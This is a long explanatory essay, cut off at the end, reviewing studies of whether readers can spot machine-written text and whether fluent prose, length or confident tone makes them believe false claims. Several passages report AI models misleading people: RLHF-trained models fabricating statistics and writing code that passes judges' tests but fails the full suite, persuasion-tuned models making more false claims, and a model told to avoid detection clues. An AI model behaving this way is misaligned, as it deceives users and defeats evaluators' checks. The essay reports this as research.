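Most people are bad at recognising machine-written prose. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) analysed 2,318 judgments of news texts, some written by models from six families, and found that participants could not tell machine writing from human writing.

People who often use models for writing can recognize machine-written text far better than people who don't. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired readers to judge whether non-fiction articles were machine-written, as half of them were. Four readers who rarely or never used models for writing caught 56.7% of the machine articles but also wrongly flagged about half of the human ones, so they did little better than chance, though they were confident in their answers. Five frequent users caught 92.7% and wrongly flagged about 4%. The majority vote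 of these five was wrong on one of 300 articles.

The frequent users most often mentioned vocabulary, such as "crucial" and "testament", followed by sentence patterns such as lists of exactly three items. The inexperienced readers often looked for the wrong things, treating any fancy word as a sign of a machine and thinking that people were more likely than models to write grammatically correct sentences.

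These five readers don't show how common the skill is, because Russell and colleagues found one person who performed almost perfectly and then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. Individual results also varied. One reader caught every article by Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 5 of 30 by OpenAI's newer o1-pro, mistaking its contractions and slang for signs of a human author. The researchers then gave o1-pro a guide to the readers' clues and told it to avoid them. The same reader caught none of the resulting 30 articles, although the five readers' majority vote was still right every time.

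According to *StoryScope* (2026), newer model versions or simple edits often remove the surface signs of machine writing. Signs in a story's structure, such as openly stated themes and a tidy chain of cause and effect, last longer because removing them takes substantial rewriting.

Fine-tuning may hide the style more thoroughly. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, GPTZero, a detection program, flagged 91% of the excerpts from prompted models and none of those from fine-tuned models. The study did not test whether frequent users of models would have done better.

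Even the best current detectors are less accurate on texts of mixed authorship. Desai and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of fully machine-written texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human texts. But when a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or polished the prose, the strongest model they tested, Claude Fable 5.2, classified the prose correctly only 81% of the time. Some of those texts were human drafts in which a model had changed about 2% of the words, so it is debatable whether they should count as machine-written.

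### Origin and truth

Readers who recognise a model's style can infer where the wording came from, but not whether the claims are right. In Russell and colleagues' study, readers could identify an article as AI-written from its overuse of "testament" without checking any of its facts. The researchers did not study accuracy because the readers rarely used it as a clue.

A reader who knows whether a person or a model wrote a text can still judge it by how often that source is right. If a model's drug summaries are usually right, the word "crucial" is no reason to reject one, even if it suggests that a model wrote it. A plain, slightly awkward style doesn't show that a person checked the dosage either, since a user can ask a model to write that way.

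Readers may also make the reverse mistake and take a false claim as a sign that a machine wrote the text. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants correctly identified 58.6% of false machine-written texts as machine-written, but only 44.6% of true ones. If people notice machine writing mostly when it is false, they will underestimate how often it is accurate.

Who supplied the ideas in a text may matter more than who worded them. A chemist who dictates her results to a model and a student who asks it to invent results could submit reports in the same style. Desai and colleagues found that current models can often tell such cases apart, because precise technical detail tends to indicate that the ideas came from a person. But a person's ideas can be wrong too, so the chemist's results still need to be checked even if a model correctly attributes them to a person.

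## Experiments on whether polish makes readers believe

Readers who cannot check a claim may still judge it by its wording. Psychologists studied this for decades before language models existed, often by showing people the same claims in forms that were easier or harder to read. In newer experiments, which use answers and messages written by models, readers often miss errors in well-written text, but it is hard to tell whether the good writing is the reason.

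### Processing fluency

Processing fluency is how easily a reader takes in a text. Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021), in *Metacognitive experiences as information*, list many things that affect it, including typeface, handwriting, the contrast between letters and background and, in speech, a familiar accent. None of these bears on whether a claim is true, but fluency theories hold that people still take ease of reading as a sign that a sentence is right.

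Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested whether people are more likely to judge a statement true when it is easier to read. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Some statements were in blue or red, which are easy to read on white, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones true more often than that.

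Psychologists often report such effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The effect of colour here was only about 0.13.

The effect may not be reliable either. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online experiments modelled on a 2008 study in which changes in colour contrast had affected belief. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster but were no more likely to believe them. When Aktepe and Heck combined their results with earlier ones, the effect looked less robust than psychologists had thought. They did not repeat Reber and Schwarz's experiment exactly, but their results still cast doubt on an effect as small as 0.13.

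Colour is also very different from prose style. Research on concrete wording is a better comparison, because it keeps the facts the same and changes the sentence. In 2010 Hansen and Wänke reported that people were more likely to believe that Dickens "wrote" a certain play than that the play "is by" Dickens. (Both were false, as Lessing wrote it.) The effect was 0.48, but the study had only 46 participants. Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons (2019), in *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements*, published their plan and then repeated the study with 246 people in person and 220 online. They found effects of 0.08 and 0.11, and both confidence intervals included zero. A page of good prose may affect belief more than a change of verb does, but these results give no reason to assume so.

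The evidence that repetition makes readers believe a statement is much stronger than the evidence that polish does. People tend to rate a statement as more truthful when they see it again, and earlier research put the average effect at about 0.49. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) gathered 182 studies of this effect, with 31,184 participants. Repetition could be a bigger risk than smooth wording for readers of machine text, because different models often give similar answers. Someone who asks three models the same question may therefore read the same false claim three times.

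In five experiments with 712 participants, *Truth feels easy* found that people generally find statements they know to be true easier to read than statements they know to be false. If true statements usually feel easier, people could reasonably learn to use that feeling as a clue to truth. But that ease comes from the statement matching what the reader already knows. A model's sentence about an unfamiliar drug may be easy to read only because it is short and grammatical.

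### Long words and judgements of the author

Readers also judge the person behind a text. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2006) surveyed 110 Stanford undergraduates, and 86.4% admitted they had used complicated language to make an essay seem more valid or intelligent. He then ran five experiments with Stanford students to test whether this works.

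| What changed | Students | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest available synonyms in application essays | 71 | 0.67 | −2.1 |
| Two translations of Descartes, readers told the author | 39 in all | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| The same translations, author anonymous | as above | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Shorter synonyms in a sociology abstract | 85 | 4.80 | 4.26 |
| Typeface | 51 | 4.50 | 4.04 |
| Printer low on toner | 27 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

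The top row gives the students' willingness to admit the applicant, from −7 to 7. The other rows give their ratings of the author's intelligence, from 1 to 7.

Long words lowered the ratings. Oppenheimer replaced every noun, verb and adjective in the application essays with its longest synonym in a computer thesaurus, so the ratings could have fallen just because the replacements were clumsy. To test this, he replaced long words with short ones in the sociology abstract by a similarly mechanical method. Students judged the simplified abstract's author more intelligent than the original's, which clumsy replacement alone would not explain.

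The evidence is weaker than the consistent direction of the results suggests. The application essays also had a moderately complex version, and the published statistics imply that differences as large as those among the three versions would arise by chance about 9% of the time, above the usual limit of 5%. A separate test of whether ratings fell steadily as complexity rose does meet that limit. The typeface result meets it only in a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that the harder-to-read typeface raised ratings.

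The last experiment reversed the effect. Faint, streaky print is hard to read, but students could see that the printer was to blame. Oppenheimer thinks they tried not to hold the print against the author and overcorrected. The result is tentative because there were only 27 students, but it suggests that readers can discount how easy or hard a text is to read when they know the cause is irrelevant.

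These results don't imply that readers will think highly of every polished text. The noun-heavy sentences that Reinhart and colleagues found in GPT-4o's prose can be grammatical and well organised but still tiring to read. Oppenheimer also warns that experts may find jargon easy to read and mistrust an author who avoids it. His students rated the author's intelligence rather than the truth of the text, so they may have thought an author clever and still doubted the claim.

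### Errors in machine answers

*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) found that programmers failed to recognise wrong answers 39% of the time, even though they could run the code. The study gave 12 programmers, mostly students, questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another. For each question, they judged one answer by a human programmer and one by ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They could also search the web and read documentation, but could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or put it to ChatGPT. Each had 20 minutes and got through about five questions.

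Seven of the 12 participants said they had believed wrong answers because the explanations seemed logical and the solutions were thorough and easy to read. Six blamed their lack of expertise, although Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and missed errors.

The programmers still rated the human answers higher for correctness, giving them an average of 4.41 out of 5 and ChatGPT's 3.21, and they preferred the human answer 65% of the time. When they preferred ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong in 77% of cases. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions wrongly, so one would expect about 63% even if preference had nothing to do with correctness.

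A more serious limit is that the people asking had accepted all the human answers as solutions, so there was no set of wrong human answers for comparison. Programmers also miss errors in badly written answers, and without knowing how often, we can't tell how many errors in ChatGPT's answers went unnoticed because of its style.

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public's questions, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians sorted GPT-3's answers into higher and lower accuracy. In the main experiment, 96 people without medical training each rated ten answers without knowing whether a doctor or GPT-3 had written them.

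| Reader's judgement | Doctors | GPT-3, higher accuracy | GPT-3, lower accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Understood the answer (1–5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1–5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

The less accurate answers did at least as well as the doctors' answers on every measure, with no statistically significant difference on trust or validity. The doctors' answers were slightly longer, averaging 47 words against 40, so length can't explain this, but poor writing by the doctors might. One doctor, explaining how to tape a football player's fingers, misspelled "circulation" and "if" and ran several instructions together. GPT-3's answer was tidy but less specific.

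Some of the answers the study classed as "low accuracy" may have been vague rather than wrong, because an answer fell into that group if three physicians marked it "maybe" accurate and the fourth marked it accurate. Three of the four physicians also rated the doctors' answers, knowing the source of each answer, and scored GPT-3 much lower for accuracy. Six other physicians who did not know the source found no significant difference. The experiment is good evidence that lay readers like tidy machine answers, but weaker evidence that those answers deserved less trust than the doctors'.

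Clear machine writing can also help people recognise the truth. In *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) asked 697 people to judge tweets on topics such as vaccines, climate change and the shape of the Earth. Some tweets came from Twitter users and others from GPT-3, which was told to write either accurate or false ones.

| Share of tweets that readers judged true | Twitter users | GPT-3 |
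|---|---|---|
| True tweets | 72% | 84% |
| False tweets | 8% | 11% |

People were more likely to believe GPT-3's tweets, by 12 points when the tweets were true but only 3 when they were false. Overall, they judged GPT-3's tweets more accurately and faster. Spitale and colleagues suggest that GPT-3's text was easier to understand. But the two sets of tweets made different claims, so GPT-3's may have stated more familiar facts. The participants were also taking a quiz about false information, on topics where most people already have an opinion. Someone scrolling past a false claim about an unfamiliar medicine has no quiz prompting them to look for errors and no existing opinion to compare it with.

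GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are several generations behind the models people use in late 2026, so their error rates are out of date. Readers' habits may have changed less, although readers who seldom find errors may stop checking for them.

### Length, detail and confident tone

A model's answer usually differs from a human one in several ways at once. ChatGPT's answers in the programming study were about a quarter longer than the human ones. In a larger comparison of 2,000 pairs, Kabir and colleagues found that ChatGPT's answers contained more language associated with confidence, often phrases such as "this will certainly fix it", and less warning about risks. A programmer who believes such an answer may be responding to the promise that it will work, the number of steps or the quality of the prose.

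*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) separated the effects of stated confidence and length. Three models, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, answered multiple-choice or trivia questions. Each answer came in nine versions, with three levels of stated confidence and three lengths. The shortest was a single sentence of about nine words, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." The short explanations typically had 24 to 34 words, and the long ones 64 to 115. In this part of the research, 179 people estimated the probability that each answer was right.

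Explanations of a hundred words made people more confident than a bare sentence did, but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues calculated how often people gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. People scored 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the bare sentence, and the statistical test favoured no difference between the two.

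The longer explanations in this experiment also gave more reasons, and readers may have sensibly thought that a model with several reasons was more likely to be right. The result shows that length and detail together can mislead, but the researchers did not vary how well the explanations were written.

Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, come closer to varying polish alone. They had GPT-3.5 improve passages from research papers on language processing, using requests scientists commonly make, such as "Please polish the following text". Twenty researchers in the field then compared originals with edited versions, 200 pairs in all.

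The edited versions did better on clarity (an effect of 0.38) and excitement (0.26). The effect on trustworthiness was only 0.10 and narrowly missed statistical significance. Even that may partly reflect clarity, because the definition of trustworthiness included presenting arguments clearly. If the result holds up, experts can find a text easier to follow without trusting it much more.

Miletić and Falk call this a pilot, and each pair had only two raters. They chose pairs from those in which the editing had made the most difference, so typical edits probably matter less. The editing also changed some of the content, because GPT-3.5 often removed references. Missing references could lower an expert's trust and hide some of the benefit of smoother prose. Experts also have other ways to judge a paper in their own field, whereas lay readers may have to rely more on the writing.

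Setting the studies side by side shows the gap between controlling the text and measuring belief:

| Study | What differed between the texts | What readers judged |
|---|---|---|
| Reber and Schwarz | Colour | Truth |
| Henderson and colleagues | Wording of single sentences | Truth |
| Oppenheimer | Vocabulary, translation or print | Author's intelligence or suitability |
| Kabir and colleagues | Content, length, tone and style | Correctness and quality |
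| Shekar and colleagues | Content and style | Validity and trust |
| Spitale and colleagues | Content and style | Truth |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Length, detail and stated confidence | Chance of being right |
| Miletić and Falk | Style, with some changes of content | Clarity and trust |

Most experiments that tightly controlled content either changed something much smaller than the style of a whole text or did not measure whether readers believed a particular claim. Researchers could isolate polish by writing a clumsy and a polished version of each answer, with the same claims, length and stated confidence, and making half of the answers false. If polish raised belief mainly in the true answers, clear writing would be helping readers judge what is true, but if it raised belief equally in true and false answers, it would be persuading readers without informing them.

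### Whether readers allow for machine authorship

Oppenheimer's students made allowances for a bad printer because they could see the problem. Readers who know that a program can produce warm, careful prose in seconds might similarly stop giving people credit for sending it. Zhu and Molnar (2025) tested this in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*.

In Zhu and Molnar's experiment, 647 American adults imagined receiving an email from a person named Alex. It was a thank-you note, an application to be a nanny, a cover letter or feedback on a project. ChatGPT had written all four, with light editing. Zhu and Molnar told some participants that Alex had written the message unaided, and others that Alex had generated it with AI and changed nothing. They told a third group that either was possible, and a fourth group nothing about AI. Participants then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, intelligence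 and trustworthiness, which the researchers combined into a score with an average of 0.

Alex scored 0.39 as a human author and −0.94 as someone who had used AI, a very large difference (d = 1.69). Participants who heard nothing about AI gave a score of 0.43, not significantly different from the score for a human author, so they seem to have given Alex full credit for the writing. Reminding participants that Alex could have used AI lowered the score to 0.13, which is 0.26 below the human author's score. The gap between the human and AI scores is 1.33, so if these readers were averaging the two scores by how likely they thought each case was, they put the chance that Alex had used AI at about 20%.

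Zhu and Molnar consider even these impressions too positive, because 46% of the participants had used a chatbot to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. That comparison is loose, since someone who used a chatbot once in two weeks probably wrote many other messages without it, and editing a draft is not the same as generating all of it. So 19% could be a reasonable guess. Making no allowance for AI, as readers did when nobody mentioned it, is harder to defend.

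This also tested how people see a sender, not whether they believe a claim. The distinction matters for disclosure. Learning that a program wrote a thank-you note removes much of the point, because part of the note's value is that somebody took the trouble to write it, but a correct dosage is just as useful whoever typed it. In a further experiment by Shekar and colleagues, labelling the medical answers as coming from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI had little effect on most ratings. The main exception was that people trusted GPT-3's more accurate answers more when these were labelled as a doctor's. The same label did not significantly raise trust in the less accurate answers.

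Disclosure therefore does little to help readers separate accurate machine answers from inaccurate ones. It can also penalise people for being honest about using AI. Zhu and Molnar cite research in which people rated an apology as less sincere, and were less willing to forgive, when they knew that AI had helped to write it. The penalty was smaller if the AI had only translated the apology or corrected its grammar. Since senders can avoid the penalty by saying nothing, they are likely to disclose AI use least often when knowing about it would change the reader's opinion most.

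### Stated uncertainty and its cost

A model's wording can leave out useful information about how likely it is to be right. Steyvers and colleagues found that the probabilities models assigned internally to their answers separated right from wrong fairly well, scoring 0.75 to 0.78 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60. On the multiple-choice questions, they also overestimated how often the models were right. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so some of this overestimate may have come from people expecting the models to do as well as usual.

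Readers were much less confident when an explanation began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure", with "somewhat sure" in between. When the phrase matched the model's internal probability, readers' estimates were closer to the truth and better separated right answers from wrong ones. However, the researchers only simulated this matching. They showed readers each version whether or not it fitted the model's real confidence, and afterwards kept only the judgements where it did.

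Participants' estimates improved when the stated confidence matched the model's actual confidence, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most lacked the specialist knowledge to find a better answer, so a warning that the model might be wrong was of limited use to them. Across these experiments they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39%.

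Hedging can also mislead. When told to hedge, GPT-3.5 wrote that it was "not completely sure" that two carts stuck together after a collision have the same velocity, although they do. A model that hedges everything would make readers doubt its right answers as much as its wrong ones. Preference training tends to reward confident wording, so it may also discourage hedges that are warranted.

A model's statement of doubt is most useful to readers who can check the answer. Ten of the 12 programmers in the study by Kabir and colleagues stressed the need to verify ChatGPT's answers, and participants suggested adding links to official documentation and a way to run code beside the answer. Participants tended to miss errors when checking meant running a program or reading a long manual. A programmer with 20 minutes to check several answers would save time if the model marked the two lines it was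 least sure of.

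## Tests of whether a model's polish follows its accuracy

A model's false answers can be as specific and well phrased as its true ones, because of how developers train and score it. Readers who judge its accuracy by its polish can therefore be misled. By contrast, people's writing often shows when they don't know a subject. A student who hasn't read a novel, for example, writes vaguely about its themes, and the examiner notices.

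### How a false answer comes out well written

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", DeepSeek gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", and Meta's Llama gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games". None of the chatbots had searched the web, and all three got both the title and the year wrong. Each title would suit a computer science dissertation, and their wording doesn't help a reader choose between them.

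The paper's explanation is that some parts of language follow patterns and others don't. Correct spelling appears in millions of training sentences, so a model soon stops producing errors like "Greatings". But nothing about a person's name predicts their birthday, so the model has to have retained the date from its training data. One would therefore expect a model to learn the form of a sentence long before it learns isolated facts, and to write well even when it lacks the facts.

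Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate from this idea. They compare writing with an easier task, which is to say whether a given statement is valid. In their version of the task, half the statements are valid and half are errors picked at random. Any base model can do it. If there are |E| possible errors, the model counts a statement as valid when it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|. The result is

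error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their true share. It is small when the model is well calibrated, meaning its probabilities match actual frequencies.

The proof depends on probabilities adding up to 1. When a model classifies a valid statement as an error, nearly all of the probability that belonged to that statement goes to errors instead. Each error that the model classifies as valid also gets a probability of more than 1/|E|. For birthdays, every person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.003. A calibrated model that misclassifies 10% of birthday statements would get at least about 20% wrong when writing them.

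*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, gives a similar bound for facts with no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence in the training text is true.

Neither result makes false answers inevitable in a finished product, since a model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors. The bounds apply to base models, which imitate their training text, so they don't explain why false answers persist after the later stages of training.

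### Why scoring rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame models' guessing on how developers score them. Most tests developers compete on give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model trained to do well on them should guess whenever it doesn't know the answer.

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Each can answer 70 correctly and has a one in five chance of guessing each of the others right. One answers "I don't know" to those 30 and scores 70, while the other guesses and scores about 76, with about 24 wrong answers. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, the guesser's score would drop to about 52, and guessing would raise a score on average only when a guess was more likely to be right than wrong. Kalai and colleagues want developers to mark the main tests more like this. They think adding a few special tests for hallucination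 won't help while all the others reward hallucinating.

This kind of marking also affects style. A student bluffing about a date writes "September 30" because "sometime in autumn" earns no marks. Such marking favours the answer that readers will find more convincing, since a precise date looks more like something the writer has looked up.

This argument doesn't measure how much of the problem incentives cause. Developers also have a reason to reduce false answers, since customers complain about them. The paper cites research in which preference training reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

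### What raters notice

Preference training depends on people comparing answers. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested what these people notice. The models were early and fairly small, so their error rates are out of date, but the findings about raters are probably less dated.

In the first experiment, one group of online workers scored 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5 by their own standards. A second group marked whether each text contained particular kinds of error. Refusals to answer lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The second group also agreed less about factual errors (0.64) than about refusals (0.94), on a scale where 1 is complete agreement.

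In the second experiment, the researchers added a hidden instruction to each request. In some requests they told the model to write "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and in others to write as if it were unsure of the topic. The online workers then looked for errors in the responses. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves.

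The workers found too few factual errors overall, and they missed more in assertive texts than in cautious ones. The cautious tone also misled them into thinking those texts contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, when the researchers found fewer. The researchers suspect that the cautious texts were more accurate mainly because they were shorter and claimed less.

Another pair of instructions asked for either simple or complex language. The workers' estimates hardly changed between the two, even though the researchers found fewer factual errors in the complex texts. But in asking for complex language, the researchers told the model to write as an expert, which may have changed the content as well as the wording. They also knew what they were testing when they checked the texts, and they acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased.

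More assertive texts got higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. The correlation doesn't establish whether an assertive tone raises scores or better answers sound more assertive. Either way, training a model on such scores will reward assertiveness.

### Training for approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) carried out such training and measured its effects in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (RLHF is preference training with human feedback). They used two models with about seven billion parameters each, which is tiny by 2026 standards.

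One model answered questions about long passages, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote short programs, each of which could be checked with an average of 34 tests. The researchers trained both models with rewards that stood in for human approval. For the questions, they tried two rewards, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and one based on the public's votes between chatbots. For the programs, the reward was passing the two easiest tests, because people checking a program usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

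Thirty-five people with experience in reading and answering questions judged the arguments, and ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They didn't know whether an output came from before or after the training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs judged right, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
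| Questions, public votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the models were right only slightly more often, but human judges approved of them more. In the top row, the judges ended up doing worse than chance. They spent at least as long on the outputs produced after training, so they had not become careless.

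For the questions, judges had three minutes and passages of about 5,000 word fragments, which would take most people around a quarter of an hour to read, so they had to rely largely on the model's argument. People with unlimited time would presumably have done much better, but many readers spend less than three minutes on a chatbot's answer.

Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which exposed the error. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and the evidence it made up was more convincing. When asked about the effects of shifting money to open-access journals, the earlier version offered some general reasoning. The later version gave a quotation with named researchers and a gain of $16 billion a year for the American economy, evidence that Wen and colleagues class as fabricated. A judge accepted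 the answer because of the statistics.

The training removed inconsistencies without correcting the answers, so readers lost one of their best clues that an answer was wrong. Graham's link between consistency and truth depends on the writer being honest, so it doesn't justify trusting a model's argument for being consistent.

Training made the wrong programs harder to read, with fewer named parts and more tangled loops, so polish was not what misled people. Judges who couldn't follow the logic ran their own tests instead, and the programs passed those. In one example, a program written after the training passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The version from before the training passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the judge's first test. Training a model for approval reinforces whatever wins its judges' approval, which may be clumsy code or smooth prose.

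Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct answers. These models got more answers right, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. The harm came from rewarding answers that people approved of but nobody had checked. Current models are also trained on many tasks with checkable answers, so the harm should be smallest in fields such as mathematics and programming, provided that the checks are thorough.

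### Persuasion and accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested much larger models, up to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a given position. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers assessed 466,769 factual claims from these conversations.

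They rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the figure depended heavily on what made a model persuasive.

| Change | Effect on opinion, in points | Effect on the share of accurate claims, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.29 | −10 to −16 in GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o |
| OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 | +3.50 | −12.5 |
| Choosing the replies that a scoring program predicted would persuade most (open models) | +2.32 | −2.2 |
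| Training on earlier persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.26, could be chance | +4.9 |
| Telling a large Llama model to invent information | −0.73, could be chance | −2.5 |
| Ten times as much computation in the first stage of training (open models) | +1.83 | up |

The most persuasive of the eight strategies was to give people a lot of information, and each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. Otherwise it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. People therefore received roughly ten false claims per conversation instead of about two.

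The false claims do not seem to have made the conversations more persuasive. When the researchers told a Llama model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive after controlling for the total number of claims. A better explanation for the false claims is that a model asked for 25 facts runs out of accurate ones and keeps producing claims, as the theory of guessing would predict.

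Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The last row of the table is an exception. When the researchers gave open models of different sizes the same later training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. The trade-off therefore comes from particular instructions and training methods rather than a general law. Newer models were not always more accurate, though. The share of inaccurate claims was about 13 percentage points higher for GPT-4.5 than for GPT-3.5, which was over two years older.

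A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of the claims. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers, which is good enough for comparing averages, but it can still be wrong about individual claims. The study also measured changes of opinion and numbers of facts rather than the quality of the prose, so it is best read as a warning about detail. The conversations with the most facts were the least reliable, even though readers reasonably take many specific facts as a sign that someone knows the subject.

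### Clues that remain in the answer

Steyvers and colleagues found that a model's internal probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* notes that the later stages of training reduce hallucination but worsen calibration. A finished model may therefore make fewer false statements than its base version, while its probabilities are a less reliable guide to which statements are false.

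A reader without access to those probabilities can ask the same question again. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although the real date is in autumn. Any one of these replies could pass for knowledge, but the disagreement between them shows that the model was guessing. In an essay, a guessed figure might similarly change from one draft to the next.

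Agreement between answers is weaker evidence than disagreement, because a model can repeat a mistake. In ten separate attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", the same model answered 2 or 3, when the right answer is 1.

A model's stated confidence could in principle help readers judge its accuracy. Cautious wording went with fewer errors in the study by Hosking and colleagues, but a single hidden instruction had produced the caution. Companies that build products on a model can add such instructions, and readers usually don't see them. A confident answer may mean that the model has good grounds, or that someone has told it to sound like an expert. Wording is a usable guide only when a developer has matched it to the model's accuracy and nobody has changed it since.

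### Where models are more accurate than people

None of this means that readers should trust models less than people, because in a few demanding fields current models are right more often.

In October 2026 Microsoft published results for a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO in the journal *Science*. Earlier medical AI typically took all of a patient's symptoms and test results at once. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), MAI-DxO works in steps, simulating a panel of clinical experts who decide what to ask about the patient's history and what matters in the physical examination. They then order tests, consider the results and order more if needed, revising their working diagnosis as they go.

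Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company's diagnostic system reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist physicians with reference materials did so in 36%. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that physicians without textbooks or online references scored 22% and a cheaper version of the system scored 81%.

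| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians with references |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The hard cases are unfair to generalists, who would normally refer such patients, and EconoTimes points out that the study did not include teams of specialists. This objection is weaker for the emergency cases, where the system still led by 33 points. A more serious limit is that all the patients were simulated, so a correct diagnosis doesn't show that a real patient would describe the symptoms as clearly or be better off afterwards. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to the system and doctors will assess them independently.

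Real cases already provide some evidence. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a study by researchers at Harvard Medical School and the same Boston hospital. They gave an OpenAI model the cases of patients the emergency department had already treated, and graded its diagnoses at three points between arrival and admission. The model matched the doctors and often did better.

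Differences this large outweigh anything a reader could learn from the writing. If polish doubled the odds that a physician's diagnosis was right, as in the earlier invented example, a physician's well-written diagnoses of the hard cases would be right about 53% of the time, still far below the system's 83%. A patient who preferred the physician's report for its more natural voice would be making a bad choice.

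The system was also wrong in about 52 of the 304 hard cases. The published scores don't show whether its reasoning read any worse in those cases, and the experiments on training give no reason to expect that it did. Someone relying on the system would have good reason to trust its diagnoses overall, but might not be able to tell from the text which ones to doubt.

### Reports that overstated the results

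Diagnosis is an unusually favourable case, because each answer is short and someone knows whether it is right. Models do worse when they describe their own open-ended work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a method for training language models. The method had to be as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the researchers' method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

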